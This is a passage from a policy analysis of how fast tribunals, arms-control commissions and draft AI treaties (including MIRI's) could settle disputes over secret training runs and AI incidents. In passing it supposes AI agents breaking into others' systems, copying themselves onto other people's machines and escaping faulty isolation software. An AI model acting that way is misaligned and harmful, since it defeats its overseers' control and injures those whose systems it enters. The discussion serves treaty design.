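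Athletes consent when they sign the conditions for taking part, which bind them to the Olympic Charter and its clause on disputes. The organisers control the starting lists, so they can carry out a ruling immediately. The service is also free, so nobody has to wait for a deposit to arrive.

Hall & Wilcox's *Milano Cortina 2026 Winter Olympics* summarises the nine cases from the most recent Games. The quickest took one day, from 28 to 29 January. A Russian skier, Aleksandr Bolshunov, lost because his dispute had arisen in December, before the period that the division covers. Other cases missed the 24-hour target. The Italian biathlete Rebecca Passler, for example, waited four days for a hearing on her doping suspension. No applicant won, and four of the nine lost because the division had no jurisdiction. Lawyers argued about jurisdiction even under a clause this broad, and they would argue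 about it much longer under a new AI treaty.

The panels also save time by leaving much of the judgment to the sports bodies. When the international skeleton federation banned a new British helmet, the panel asked whether the federation had applied its rules reasonably, and left the British side to prove that the helmet complied. It did not study the helmet's aerodynamics itself. An AI tribunal could work about as fast if a treaty's technical staff had already ordered a halt and the judges only had to decide whether the order was reasonable. It would take longer if it had to calculate the size of the training run itself.

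Even a one-day wait for a hearing can be too long. On 12 February officials removed the Ukrainian skeleton racer Vladyslav Heraskevych from the starting list because his helmet showed Ukrainian athletes killed in the war. He applied to the division that day and had a hearing the next day, but by then he already knew he had lost his chance to race, according to the Associated Press's *Heraskevych loses appeal* (2026).

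The division depends on the Games' fixed dates, which let arbitrators clear their diaries for a few weeks. The same court ran a similar service for the 2026 football World Cup, with rulings due in 48 hours, as *The 48 Hours That Can Change the World Cup* describes. AI incidents can happen at any time, so an AI body would have to pay people to be on call all year.

### Small questions and limited remedies

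ITLOS can decide some cases in a month because it answers only a small part of the dispute. If a country detains a foreign fishing boat, the boat's home state can ask for its release in return for a bond, which is money held as security. The judges do not decide whether the crew fished illegally. According to ITLOS's *Prompt Release of Vessels and Crews*, the hearing must begin within 15 days, each side normally gets one day to speak, and the judgment must follow within 14 days of the hearing's close. In 2007 the judges took a month to set a bond of 10 million roubles for the *Hoshinmaru*, a Japanese boat held by Russia. That was less than half of what Russia had demanded, and Russia released the boat after receiving the money.

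A month is still long enough for a government to defeat the procedure. On 10 November 2022 the Marshall Islands applied for the release of an oil tanker detained by Equatorial Guinea. ITLOS's *The M/T "Heroic Idun" Case* records that the tribunal's president scheduled a hearing for 24 November. But Equatorial Guinea handed the ship and its crew to Nigeria on 11 November, so the Marshall Islands had to drop the case. A model's weights would be much easier to move, so an AI treaty would need a rule that freezes the weights and logs as soon as a government files a claim.

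Domain-name disputes already have such a rule. In 1999 ICANN, which coordinates internet addresses, adopted a procedure for complaints by trademark owners, and anyone who registers a .com address agrees to it. The complainant must prove that the address is confusingly similar to its trademark, that the holder has no legitimate interest in it, and that the holder registered and used it in bad faith. A panel can cancel or transfer the address but cannot award damages. The registrar that sold the address prevents its transfer during the case, then carries out the decision unless the loser goes to court within ten business days. The World Intellectual Property Organization handles more than 6,000 of these cases a year.

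In an AI incident, the cloud provider whose servers run the agent may be the closest thing to a registrar. Its contracts could require customers to accept a panel's order suspending an account, and it could carry out the order within minutes. The panel would only need to decide whether the agent was probably breaking into other systems, and could leave compensation for later. Suspending the account would not stop an agent that had copied itself to other people's machines. A developer that owned its servers would have to carry out the order against itself.

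### Faster procedures for companies

The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) in Paris offers companies an emergency arbitrator, who can issue temporary orders before the full tribunal exists. The ICC (2026) reports handling 287 requests since 2012. Under rules in force since June 2026, this arbitrator can order a company, before it knows about the request, not to destroy evidence or move assets. The arbitrator must then hear the company at once and can cancel the order.

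That power would suit AI cases, because a developer could delete an agent's logs in seconds. But the developer must be bound by an arbitration agreement, or at least appear to be. Hugging Face could have invoked the power against OpenAI only if a contract between them had provided for ICC arbitration.

For final rulings, the new rules add a procedure that both companies must expressly choose. The ICC's *Highly Expedited Arbitration Provisions* call for one arbitrator and an award within three months of the first case conference. The respondent first has 30 days to answer the claim, so the case would take more than four months. HSF Kramer's *ICC Arbitration Rules 2026* calls the three-month target ambitious because tribunals routinely exceeded the ICC's earlier six-month limit for ordinary cases.

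The arbitrator can save time by refusing requests for documents and deciding without witnesses. That may be fine for an unpaid bill for computing power, but a customer who claims that the provider's faulty isolation software let an agent escape needs the provider's documents to prove it. The procedure also does not let anyone add another party, so the French developer with the late data centre could not bring the supplier's builder into the same case.

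The dispute boards in FIDIC's 2017 construction contracts are quicker because their members already know the project. They have 84 days to decide a dispute, and both companies must comply even while one of them challenges the decision in arbitration. A compute treaty could set up a similar board to visit declared data centres regularly. When a dispute arose, the board's members would already know how many chips a site had and how its operators measured chip use.

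### Seven weeks at the top

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, ranks language models on a combined index of their capabilities. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at a little over three months. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* (The Decoder) reports that the lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and that the median model kept it for about seven weeks. At that rate, the lead would change nearly thirty times during a case as long as *Pulp Mills*.

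This comparison exaggerates the problem for some cases. A model that loses first place can stay in use for a long time, and replacing it does not undo any harm it caused. The turnover matters more if the tribunal has to write technical rules like the *Trail Smelter* limits, since those rules could be out of date by the time it issues a final ruling.

A faster tribunal also cannot help a government that does not know it has a case. OpenAI took about twelve weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare break-in, which is as long as a construction board gets to decide an entire dispute. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI said its models were responsible five days after the platform announced the attack. During those five days, even a tribunal able to rule in 24 hours would have had no known defendant. A strict deadline for reporting incidents might therefore save more time than any change to the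 tribunal's procedure.

### What a late ruling can still settle

A ruling on compensation can still matter years after the harm. The United States won compensation for the *Alabama*'s attacks ten years after the ship left Liverpool. A tribunal can add interest for the delay, and governments rarely disappear before they have to pay, though a company may go bankrupt.

A ruling on what a clause means, or on what care a state owes, can also guide other governments years after the training run or incident that caused the dispute has ended.

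An order to stop a training run, however, has to arrive before the run ends. Suppose the accuser in the earlier example discovers the 40-day run on day 10 and goes to the ICJ immediately. If the court acts as quickly as it did for Ukraine in 2022, its order will arrive on day 28, with twelve days of training left. If it takes as long as it did for Costa Rica, the order will arrive 80 days after the run has ended. By then the state will have the finished model, and if it is ordered to delete the model, nobody can be sure that it has deleted every copy.

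An agent spreading across other people's computers would leave even less time for a ruling. Network operators and the developer would have to contain it within hours, long before lawyers agreed on which state's law applied. A court might later decide whether they should have acted sooner.

### The evidence needed for an urgent order

Supporters of a permanent court can answer that urgent orders, known at the ICJ as provisional measures, exist for exactly this situation. Saengkrai and Yüksel (2026), in *The LaGrand effect*, list five conditions that a request must meet:

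- The court appears to have jurisdiction over the main case.
- The rights that the claimant wants to protect are plausible.
- The requested order would protect those rights.
- Without the order, the rights could suffer harm that a final judgment could not repair.
- The danger is real and imminent.

A treaty with a dispute clause would meet the first condition, and a training run due to finish in days would probably meet the last. The accused party would argue that the harm was not irreparable because it could delete the model later. The accuser could answer that a secret copy might survive.

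Plausibility may be the hardest condition, because the ICJ now examines the facts more closely at this stage, according to *Provisional Measures at the Crossroads*. In 2017 it refused urgent measures that Ukraine had requested under a treaty against financing terrorism. The court did not find the rights Ukraine claimed under that treaty plausible (Verfassungsblog, 2025), because Ukraine had not provided enough evidence of what the people supplying the money knew or intended. An accuser relying on a satellite photograph of a data centre could have the same difficulty.

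The court may also be less willing to act when nobody's life is in immediate danger. Saengkrai and Yüksel studied every request up to the end of 2024 and found that since 2001 the court had granted fewer in full and more in part. It had granted markedly fewer in cases without armed fighting or an imminent threat to life. A break-in that exposed only statistics would fall into that group. A government trying to stop a training run might argue that the model could eventually kill people, but the judges would have to accept a disputed forecast.

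A smaller request would have a better chance. The accuser could ask the court to make the other state preserve its logs and admit inspectors, but not stop the chips. The accused might also offer a promise that makes an order unnecessary. In 2009 Belgium asked the ICJ to order Senegal to keep Hissène Habré, the former president of Chad, in the country until their case ended. Senegal promised that he would stay, and the court found no urgent need for an order. A state could similarly promise not to release or copy a model, though other governments would find that promise much harder to check than Senegal's.

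Existing tribunals do not always treat requests about evidence as urgent. BIICL's *Provisional Measures in Investor-State Arbitration* (2023) found that tribunals took 81 days to decide requests about an investor's safety but 185 days to decide requests to preserve evidence. Individual decisions took from one day to 897. Opinio Juris' *I Did the Math! (Provisional Measures and the ICJ)* (2022) found ICJ waits of up to about 54 days just for the hearing, and Gapsa, in *How Urgent is Urgent?*, concludes from a statistical study that the court's urgent proceedings are unpredictable. An AI treaty could set a deadline of two or three days for orders to preserve logs, since obeying one is a small burden even if the accusation is false.

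A mistaken order to stop training would cost more. At the earlier rental price of $2.50 per chip per hour, leaving 1,000 chips idle for 60 days would waste $3.6 million, and the developer might also lose customers to a rival. The treaty could require the accuser to deposit a bond to cover such losses, which would discourage governments from using urgent requests to slow foreign competitors.

### Who carries out the order

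The ICJ can act within a day, as it did for Germany in March 1999. Arizona was about to execute Walter LaGrand, a German citizen whom the authorities had not told of his right to contact his consulate. Germany filed its case the evening before the execution. The next day, the court ordered the United States to take all measures at its disposal to prevent the execution, and the State Department passed the order to Arizona's governor without comment. Arizona executed LaGrand that same day. Governments and scholars had long disagreed about whether such orders were binding. In 2001, the court ruled that they were and that the United States had breached this one.

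Despite that ruling, states often disobey the court's urgent orders. Völkerrechtsblog's *In the Public Eye* (2026) reports that states have failed to comply with the substance of the orders in around 50% of cases since 2001. In March 2022 the court ordered Russia to halt its invasion of Ukraine, but Russia continued the war (The Journal, 2024). In 2024 the court decided that it had no jurisdiction over Ukraine's claim that the invasion itself violated the Genocide Convention. Judges who act quickly may have to rely on a view of their own jurisdiction that they later reject.

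In the 2019 case, ITLOS ordered Russia to release the Ukrainian sailors and ships immediately, but Russia took several months to return them. The sailors went home in a prisoner exchange that September, and the ships followed in November.

The 50% figure includes cases about wars and alleged genocides, in which a government may see obeying as a threat to its survival or its main political aims. An order to pause one training run would usually demand less. But a government that thought the model was essential to its security might resist just as strongly, and it could claim to have stopped while continuing at another site.

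States have a much better record of complying with orders to report. According to Völkerrechtsblog, they have always filed a compliance report when the ICJ required one. Since February 2026, the court's amended rules have provided for publishing these reports (Open Legal Blog Archive, *The ICJ's New Rules on Provisional Measures Reports*, 2026). A report can be false or uninformative, so in a compute case it would be of little use unless inspectors could check it against the chips' own records.

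Someone in the accused state must also have the power to make a private company obey. An AI treaty could require each member to name an agency with legal authority to suspend a training run or disconnect an agent when the tribunal orders it. Without such an agency, a federal government might only forward the order, as the State Department did in 1999.

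## What do arms-control and draft AI treaties use instead of a court?

Arms-control treaties usually leave compliance disputes to their member governments. Two rivals may set up a private commission of their own officials, while a treaty with many members may refer disputes to a council elected from among them. Most draft AI treaties copy one of these arrangements. Both let governments bargain in secret and sometimes act quickly, but the people deciding a dispute often work for one side or its allies.

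### A commission without a judge

The United States and the Soviet Union created the Standing Consultative Commission in 1972, along with their first limits on nuclear missiles and missile defences. A consultative commission is a standing body of the parties' own officials that discusses compliance in private and cannot impose a decision. Each government sent a commissioner, a deputy and advisers to at least two sessions a year. Neither government could publish the proceedings without the other's consent.

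Each government watched the other with satellites and decided for itself whether it had seen a violation. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, explain that no independent organisation collected data or judged disputes. An official who saw something suspicious could raise it in the commission, and the other side could explain it or change what it was doing. If it did neither, the accuser could only keep complaining or leave the treaty.

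Many of the early disputes were about the meaning of words. According to *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000), most American complaints under the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty concerned conduct that the treaty did not clearly allow or prohibit, and the two governments responded by writing agreed statements on terms such as "testing in ABM mode". The parties to a compute treaty could likewise write an agreed statement on whether repeated calculations count towards a limit.

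The commission was less useful when a government did not want an agreed answer. According to NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, the two countries had promised to discuss limits on any future defences based on new physical principles. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced that the treaty already allowed it to develop and test such systems. The Soviet Union disagreed, and the commission had no power to decide which government was right.

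### Six years over one radar

The commission's best-known dispute was over a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, because a radar deep inland might help guide a nationwide missile defence. The Krasnoyarsk radar was more than 465 miles from the nearest border and faced across 2,500 miles of Soviet territory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989).

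American intelligence detected the radar in July 1983. The US commissioner, General Richard Ellis, then told his Soviet counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, that it broke the treaty, according to The Washington Times' *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*. The Soviet Union replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted. It also complained about new American radars in Greenland and Britain. Podvig and Woolf think that complaint had some technical merit, but the Soviet Union never got the United States to drop its accusation in exchange for the Soviets dropping theirs.

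Evidence against the Soviet explanation gradually accumulated. Soviet officials conceded in the commission that the radar would be poor at tracking space objects. In 1987 three members of the US Congress visited the site and concluded that the radar's location and direction broke the treaty, although they largely agreed that it could not manage a missile defence. Vitaly Katayev, a Soviet official, had already written in an internal note of December 1986 that the radar contradicted the treaty, but his government went on denying this in public for almost three more years.

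Much of the bargaining took place outside the commission. The State Department's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk* describes options that Secretary of State George Shultz had discussed with the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. One was to dismantle the radar and perhaps build a space facility on the site. Another paired dismantling with a statement of satisfaction with the ABM Treaty, so that the Soviet Union would get something in return.

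In August 1988 the United States demanded that the Soviet Union dismantle the radar. Its *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988) rejected even a complete freeze on construction and ruled out signing any new agreement on long-range nuclear weapons or space defences until the radar was dismantled. The United States also threatened to declare a material breach, a violation serious enough to let the other party suspend or end a treaty.

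The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed to dismantle the radar in September 1989. On 23 October Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar "directly and openly violated the ABM treaty". He said the country's leaders had needed time to learn the whole truth, and implied that the military had misled them.

A court could probably have decided the case sooner, since the radar's position was visible from space. But a court could not have offered Gorbachev the new arms agreement he wanted, and the Soviet Union was very unlikely to agree to appear before one. The commission clarified the dispute for both governments, which made a political settlement easier. A six-year process would be far too slow for a training run that finishes in 40 days, though it was tolerable for a huge radar that was never finished.

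### Rules bent and evidence withheld

A private commission can also agree to overlook a violation. In 2007 Russia tested an existing missile, the Topol-M, with several warheads instead of one and declared it a new type, the RS-24. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) banned adding warheads to existing types, and a new type had to look different enough for inspectors to recognise it. The two missiles were essentially identical, so American and Russian officials agreed that Russia would attach a red-painted box to the RS-24's container.

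Podvig and Woolf see this as useful flexibility, because neither government wanted a political fight. Such flexibility is easier to defend in a treaty with two members than in one with fifty. If American and Chinese officials privately agreed that an oversized training run did not count, other countries would still be keeping to the limit and might not know that the two had changed it.

The commission under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty failed when one side would not share its evidence. In 2013 the United States began complaining that Russia had tested a ground-launched cruise missile beyond the permitted range. The commission did not meet to discuss the details until late 2016, and the United States did not identify the missile as the 9M729 until late 2017. The United States apparently had convincing evidence that Russia had tested the missile from a fixed launcher and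 then deployed it on mobile ones, but showed it only to some of its allies. Russia denied the allegations, and the treaty ended in August 2019 after the United States withdrew.

Podvig and Woolf blame secrecy only in part. The treaty's inspections had also ended in 2001, relations were deteriorating, and neither government was firmly committed to saving the agreement. Even so, the case weakens the claim that private talks solve the problem of secret evidence, because an intelligence agency may be no more willing to show its sources to a rival's officials in private than to judges.

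The New START treaty of 2010 created the last of these bodies, the Bilateral Consultative Commission. Its officials met at least twice a year to settle practical questions about counting and inspecting missiles and bombers. They last met in October 2021. Russia postponed a session planned for Cairo in late 2022, and President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023. New START expired on 5 February 2026, ending its limits, inspections, data exchanges and commission.

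### A council that nobody asks to inspect

The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members, too many to rely on private talks between two governments alone, so they elect 41 members to the Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. A member that suspects another of a violation can ask it for an explanation, directly or through the council, and the other member must reply within ten days.

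The accuser can also request a challenge inspection anywhere on the other member's territory, and the accused government has no right to refuse. The council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members, or 31 of the 41, vote against it within 12 hours because the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused votes.

The accused government can still protect unrelated secrets. It has up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country to let them inside the site, and it may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. Those precautions make sense at a chemical plant, where the inspectors can still take samples. At a data centre, logging off the computers could hide the evidence the inspectors came for, so negotiators could not copy these rules unchanged.

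No member is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. A government may fear that an inspection will find nothing and clear a guilty opponent, or that the opponent will demand one in return. The procedure may still deter some cheating, but nobody can judge from its record how well it would work in a serious dispute.

Governments have used the power to ask for explanations with limited success, because a government can meet the deadline for replying without answering the questions. In October 2021, 45 members questioned Russia about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent. Russia responded within days, mostly with questions of its own.

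In the gravest cases, the council can turn to the UN General Assembly and Security Council, but the Security Council's permanent members can veto sanctions. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions against Syria after a joint investigation by the UN and the chemical weapons organisation blamed Syrian forces for chlorine attacks. Without the Security Council, the convention's members could impose only their own, milder penalties. In April 2021 they voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's right to vote in the organisation. The convention also allows members to take a dispute to the ICJ, but only if both sides agree.

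### Sanctions that return automatically

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran avoided the veto by reversing the question put to the Security Council. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. If another participant accused it of breaking them, a series of deadlines began:

1. A Joint Commission of Iran, the European Union and six powers (Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia and the United States) had 15 days to resolve the complaint.
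2. Foreign ministers then had another 15 days. A three-person advisory board could also give a non-binding opinion, either alongside the ministers or instead of them.
3. If the dispute continued, the commission had five days to consider the board's opinion.
4. An unsatisfied accuser could notify the Security Council. Unless the council voted within 30 days to continue the relief, the old UN sanctions returned.

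Any permanent member could veto the resolution to continue sanctions relief. Russia and China, which might have vetoed new sanctions, therefore could not prevent the old ones from returning. A compute treaty could likewise make access to imported AI chips lapse after a complaint unless a council voted to continue it.

The whole process was scheduled to take 65 days, but the participants could agree to extend the first two deadlines. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began exceeding its limits the following year. Britain, France and Germany started the dispute procedure in January 2020, then allowed more time for talks. They did not notify the Security Council until 28 August 2025. On 19 September a resolution to continue sanctions relief won four of the nine votes it needed, and the sanctions returned on 27 September, New York time.

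The deadlines worked once the three European governments used them, but Iran, Russia and China said the notification was invalid, partly because the Europeans had not completed the earlier steps. The Europeans said they had followed the procedure. No tribunal had jurisdiction to settle the dispute, so governments still disagree about whether the sanctions are legally in force.

The agreement handled inspections more cautiously than sanctions. If Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency could not agree on access to a suspicious site within 14 days, the Joint Commission had seven days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran then had three days to comply. Five votes from the Commission's eight members were enough for a decision, so Iran, Russia and China could not block access together. But the whole process could take 24 days, which would be long enough to remove the servers from a building.

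### Governments as judges of flight MH17

The council of a technical organisation can also decide legal disputes. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, has a council of 36 member governments whose work includes adopting aviation standards. Article 84 of the 1944 Chicago Convention also requires the council to decide disputes about that treaty that governments cannot settle by negotiation. A council member cannot vote on a dispute to which it is a party.

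On 17 July 2014 a Russian-made missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. Australia and the Netherlands, which had lost many citizens, brought a claim against Russia before the ICAO council in March 2022. Russia objected that the council had no jurisdiction, lost that argument in 2023 and withdrew from the case in June 2024. On 12 May 2025 the council found that Russia had broken its duty not to use weapons against civil aircraft in flight. ICAO said this was the first time the council had decided the merits of a dispute between members.

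The diplomats did not have to reconstruct the attack themselves because a Dutch-led criminal investigation had already traced the missile launcher to a Russian army brigade. An AI organisation's council would have a much weaker basis for a decision if its only evidence came from the developer or a rival's intelligence agency.

The decision has not yet brought the families compensation. Australia and the Netherlands asked the council to order Russia to negotiate reparations, but Russia rejected the finding and appealed to the ICJ in September 2025. Under Article 86 of the Chicago Convention, such an appeal suspends the council's decision. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

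The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar conclusion on 9 July 2025, in a case the Netherlands began five years earlier. Russia has refused to carry out that judgment too. The council took more than three years, which was faster than the court, but neither could make Russia pay.

### Days and hours in MIRI's draft

MIRI's draft treaty, which borrows heavily from the Chemical Weapons Convention, has no court. Under Article XI, a government that suspects a violation notifies the accused, which must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the accuser can take the matter to an Executive Council and request a challenge inspection.

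Once the council calls for an inspection, the accused government has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. During that time, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Each country can face at most 20 such inspections a year. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the offender give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls "Protective Actions".

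Those actions can include sabotaging an AI project with a cyberattack, seizing chips or bombing a data centre. Article XII requires credible evidence and allows only necessary and proportionate measures, as a last resort. Outside emergencies, governments should first try steps such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. An attacking government must publicly state its target and the conditions under which it will stop, and other members agree not to retaliate.

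Scher and colleagues chose five days instead of the chemical treaty's ten because digital developments spread quickly, and they say even five may be too long. They hope governments that expect a quick ruling will wait for it before attacking. But Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, more than two months before the Europeans notified the Security Council. Israel had never joined the Iran agreement and the United States had left it. The strikes show that a timetable offers little protection against governments outside the treaty, but they do not prove that members of a working treaty would also attack without waiting.

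The timetable could work well for the hidden 40-day training run. If another government discovered it on day 10 and complained at once, the explanation would be due on day 15. If the council then immediately called for an inspection, inspectors would be inside by day 16, with 24 days of training left. In an emergency, the accuser could request an inspection under Article X without waiting for an explanation, and inspectors might get in on day 11. The ICJ, acting as fast as it did for Ukraine in 2022, would issue its first order on day 28.

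All of this assumes that the council decides immediately. The draft sets deadlines for the accused government but none for the council itself.

### Can the accused block an inspection?

Under Article III of the same draft, the council begins with two members, the United States and China, who can admit others. A challenge inspection needs consensus, and the draft does not exclude the accused country from that decision. If the United States suspected a secret training run in China, China could block the inspection by refusing to agree.

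China could also prevent the council from finding a violation, since every proactive decision requires consensus. Either country can veto decisions by the treaty's technical staff, including an order to pause a run. The United States would have the same protections if China were the accuser.

An accused member could not hide everything, because American and Chinese inspectors must approve large training runs in person at declared sites, and each country can use its own satellites and spies. But challenge inspections matter most at undeclared sites, where the accused has the most reason to refuse them.

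Article XII lets a single government take protective action, including an attack, without the council's permission, and the council reviews the action only afterwards. In a dispute between the treaty's two founders, China could use its veto to keep American inspectors out of a building but not to stop an American airstrike on it. If the council later reviewed the strike, the United States could block any finding that it was unjustified. A government that suspects a violation but has no lawful way to inspect might feel more pressure to use force, which is the opposite of what the drafters want.

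Another version of the draft largely removes the veto. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes a 15-seat council made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten others elected by the treaty's members. A majority could approve an inspection, so an accused member could not block it alone. But both versions require the accused and the accuser to approve the inspection team. An accused government could use that rule to delay the inspection, unless it had accepted a list of inspectors in advance.

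| Procedure | How an inspection goes ahead | Does the accused have a vote? | Time limit for access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Automatically, unless three-quarters of the council object | No | 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country |
| Iran agreement, undeclared sites | Iran agrees, or five of eight commission members decide | Yes, one of eight | 24 days in total |
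| MIRI draft, US-China council | Both countries agree | Yes, with a veto | 24 hours after the council's call |
| MIRI draft, 15-member council | A majority approves | Yes, if it has a seat | 24 hours after the council's call |

Under the chemical treaty's voting rule, the two-member council would have no one left to vote on a dispute between China and the United States, because both would have to stand aside. The AI treaty could instead let each country demand inspections without council approval, up to the 20 a year that the draft already allows. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council can respond faster and reflects where power over AI lies. The two governments might also refuse to join without a veto, but with one, neither could lawfully enforce the treaty against the other.

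### A simpler treaty and a proposed adjudicator

An older draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), leaves much more to be decided after a dispute arises. It would ban developing AI systems above a compute limit that starts at 10²⁴ FLOP. Governments that disagree about the treaty would consult and choose a peaceful way to settle the dispute under Article 33 of the UN Charter. They could choose arbitration or the ICJ, but neither could force the other to accept either one.

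Governments would also report suspected development of highly dangerous systems to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have vetoes. They would negotiate over independent investigations and an international enforcement agency later. This makes the draft easier to sign, since governments do not have to agree on a judge or inspectors first, but a dispute could arise before anyone had the authority to investigate it.

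*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to proposing a court. Governments would first agree on broad aims, then negotiate separate protocols on particular subjects. The protocol on public safety would have five institutions: a political council, a scientific commission, an agency for standards and monitoring, a joint AI laboratory, and an "adjudicator" for disputes.

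The adjudicator would hear disputes between states under existing international law and any new rules the council adopted. It could also hear cases from countries without adequate laws, for example on liability. In the Medicare break-in, that might give an injured government an alternative to the developer's home courts, although the outline does not settle whether a company would have to appear.

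The adjudicator would send its findings to the council and recommend remedies or penalties, and the council would make the political decisions about enforcement. This would give the accused an independent finding on the law without putting judges in charge of sanctions. Governments would still have to decide how to appoint the adjudicator, whether a state could refuse to take part, and whether the council could reject a finding. If the council could do so by a simple vote, a powerful country that lost its case might get its allies to vote against the finding.

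### What governments gain by keeping the decision

Political bodies are most useful when both governments want to save the agreement. Officials can admit a mistake privately, negotiate the dispute together with other issues, and let the accused government back down without losing publicly. American negotiators used the prospect of new arms treaties to get the Krasnoyarsk radar dismantled. A tribunal can encourage a settlement, but it cannot offer a trade agreement or a presidential visit in return.

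Councils can also act on weaker evidence than courts. A judge needs enough proof to find that a state broke the law, whereas a council may need only enough suspicion to justify sending inspectors. If the inspectors find an ordinary data centre, the accused state has lost some time and privacy but has no legal finding against it.

Speed depends on the voting rules and on whether the members want to act. The chemical treaty's process is fast because an inspection goes ahead unless the council blocks it within 12 hours. Under MIRI's consensus rule, by contrast, no inspection takes place if the members do nothing. Replacing judges with diplomats also does not guarantee a quick decision, since the ICAO council took over three years to decide a single case.

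### What weaker states lose

Independent judges matter more when the accused has few allies. Under MIRI's US-China council, a smaller country could face an inspection and lose its AI chips if the two founders agreed that it had broken the rules. It could not vote on the decision or appeal it. It could complain if it suspected either founder of cheating, but that founder could block an inspection of its own site.

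Giving smaller countries seats on the council would help, though their governments might still vote with an ally or a trading partner. Even if the council got the facts right, the losing country could believe it never had a fair hearing. A tribunal would have to consider both sides' evidence and give reasons, and it could require proof of claims that a council might accept because a powerful member made them.

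Qatar's airspace dispute shows how a court can supervise a political council. In 2017 Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates closed their airspace to Qatari aircraft. Qatar complained to the ICAO council, which ruled in 2018 that it could hear the case. The four governments appealed to the ICJ, arguing among other things that the council had voted without discussing the issues or giving reasons. In 2020 the court upheld the council's jurisdiction and found that its procedure had not been fundamentally unfair.

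Independent judges examined the four governments' complaint about the council and let Qatar's case continue. The appeal took about two years and dealt only with jurisdiction. The five governments ended their wider dispute through diplomacy in January 2021, before the council had decided whether closing the airspace was lawful.

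## Have the United States and China accepted and obeyed such bodies?

The United States and China have both obeyed international trade rulings, sometimes slowly, but both have defied rulings about the use of force or control of the sea. Neither accepts the general jurisdiction of the ICJ. Their record suggests that they would be more willing to arbitrate an unpaid bill for computing power than an accusation about a secret training run.

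### The American acceptance of 1946

The United States accepted the ICJ's general jurisdiction in August 1946, a few months after the court opened. The Senate approved by 60 votes to 2, but with conditions. The most important, proposed by Senator Tom Connally, excluded matters within American domestic jurisdiction "as determined by the United States", which let the government decide for itself whether a case fell outside the court's jurisdiction. Another excluded disputes under a multilateral treaty unless every treaty member affected by the decision was also a party to the case.

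Connally's condition also weakened the United States as a claimant, because a state that sues under these declarations must let its opponent use the same exclusions. In 1957 the United States sued Bulgaria, which had shot down an Israeli airliner with Americans on board. Bulgaria replied that it had determined the matter to be within its domestic jurisdiction. The United States dropped the case in 1960.

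A case brought by Nicaragua tested the American declaration much more seriously. In early 1984 the CIA helped to mine Nicaraguan harbours, and the United States was already arming the *contra* rebels. On 6 April, expecting a lawsuit, Secretary of State George Shultz notified the UN that the declaration would immediately stop covering disputes with Central American states. Nicaragua sued three days later. The court held that the United States was bound by the six months' notice it had promised in 1946, and decided by fifteen votes to one that it could hear the case.

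The United States stopped taking part in January 1985. That October it gave six months' notice that it was ending its general acceptance, which lapsed in April 1986. In June 1986 the court found that the United States had unlawfully used force against Nicaragua and intervened in its affairs, and that it owed compensation. Under Article 94 of the UN Charter, a state that wins at the ICJ can ask the Security Council to help enforce the judgment. Nicaragua did so, and the United States vetoed the resolution. A new Nicaraguan government, which wanted better relations with Washington, dropped the claim for compensation in 1991 without receiving any.

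### Leaving one clause at a time

After 1986, other states could still sue the United States under dispute clauses in particular treaties. The United States has since withdrawn from several of these clauses, usually after losing a case or facing a new one.

In 2004 the ICJ found that American authorities had violated the consular rights of 51 Mexicans on death row and ordered a review of their convictions and sentences. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply, but in March 2005 his government withdrew from the protocol that had allowed Mexico to sue. The United States had used the same protocol to sue Iran in 1979. The Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that the ICJ's judgment was not directly enforceable in American courts and that the president could not make it enforceable on his own. Texas executed one of the Mexicans, José Medellín, that August.

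In the Medellín case, the federal government tried to comply but lacked the legal power to do so. It would also lack the power to comply with a treaty that required it to suspend a company's training run, unless Congress passed a law to carry out the treaty.

In October 2018 the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to exempt humanitarian goods from its sanctions on Iran. The Trump administration announced the same day that it was ending the 1955 treaty under which Iran had sued. It also left a protocol on diplomatic relations that Palestine had just used to challenge the United States for moving its embassy to Jerusalem. Leaving a treaty does not end a case that has already begun, and the United States continued to defend itself against Iran in court.

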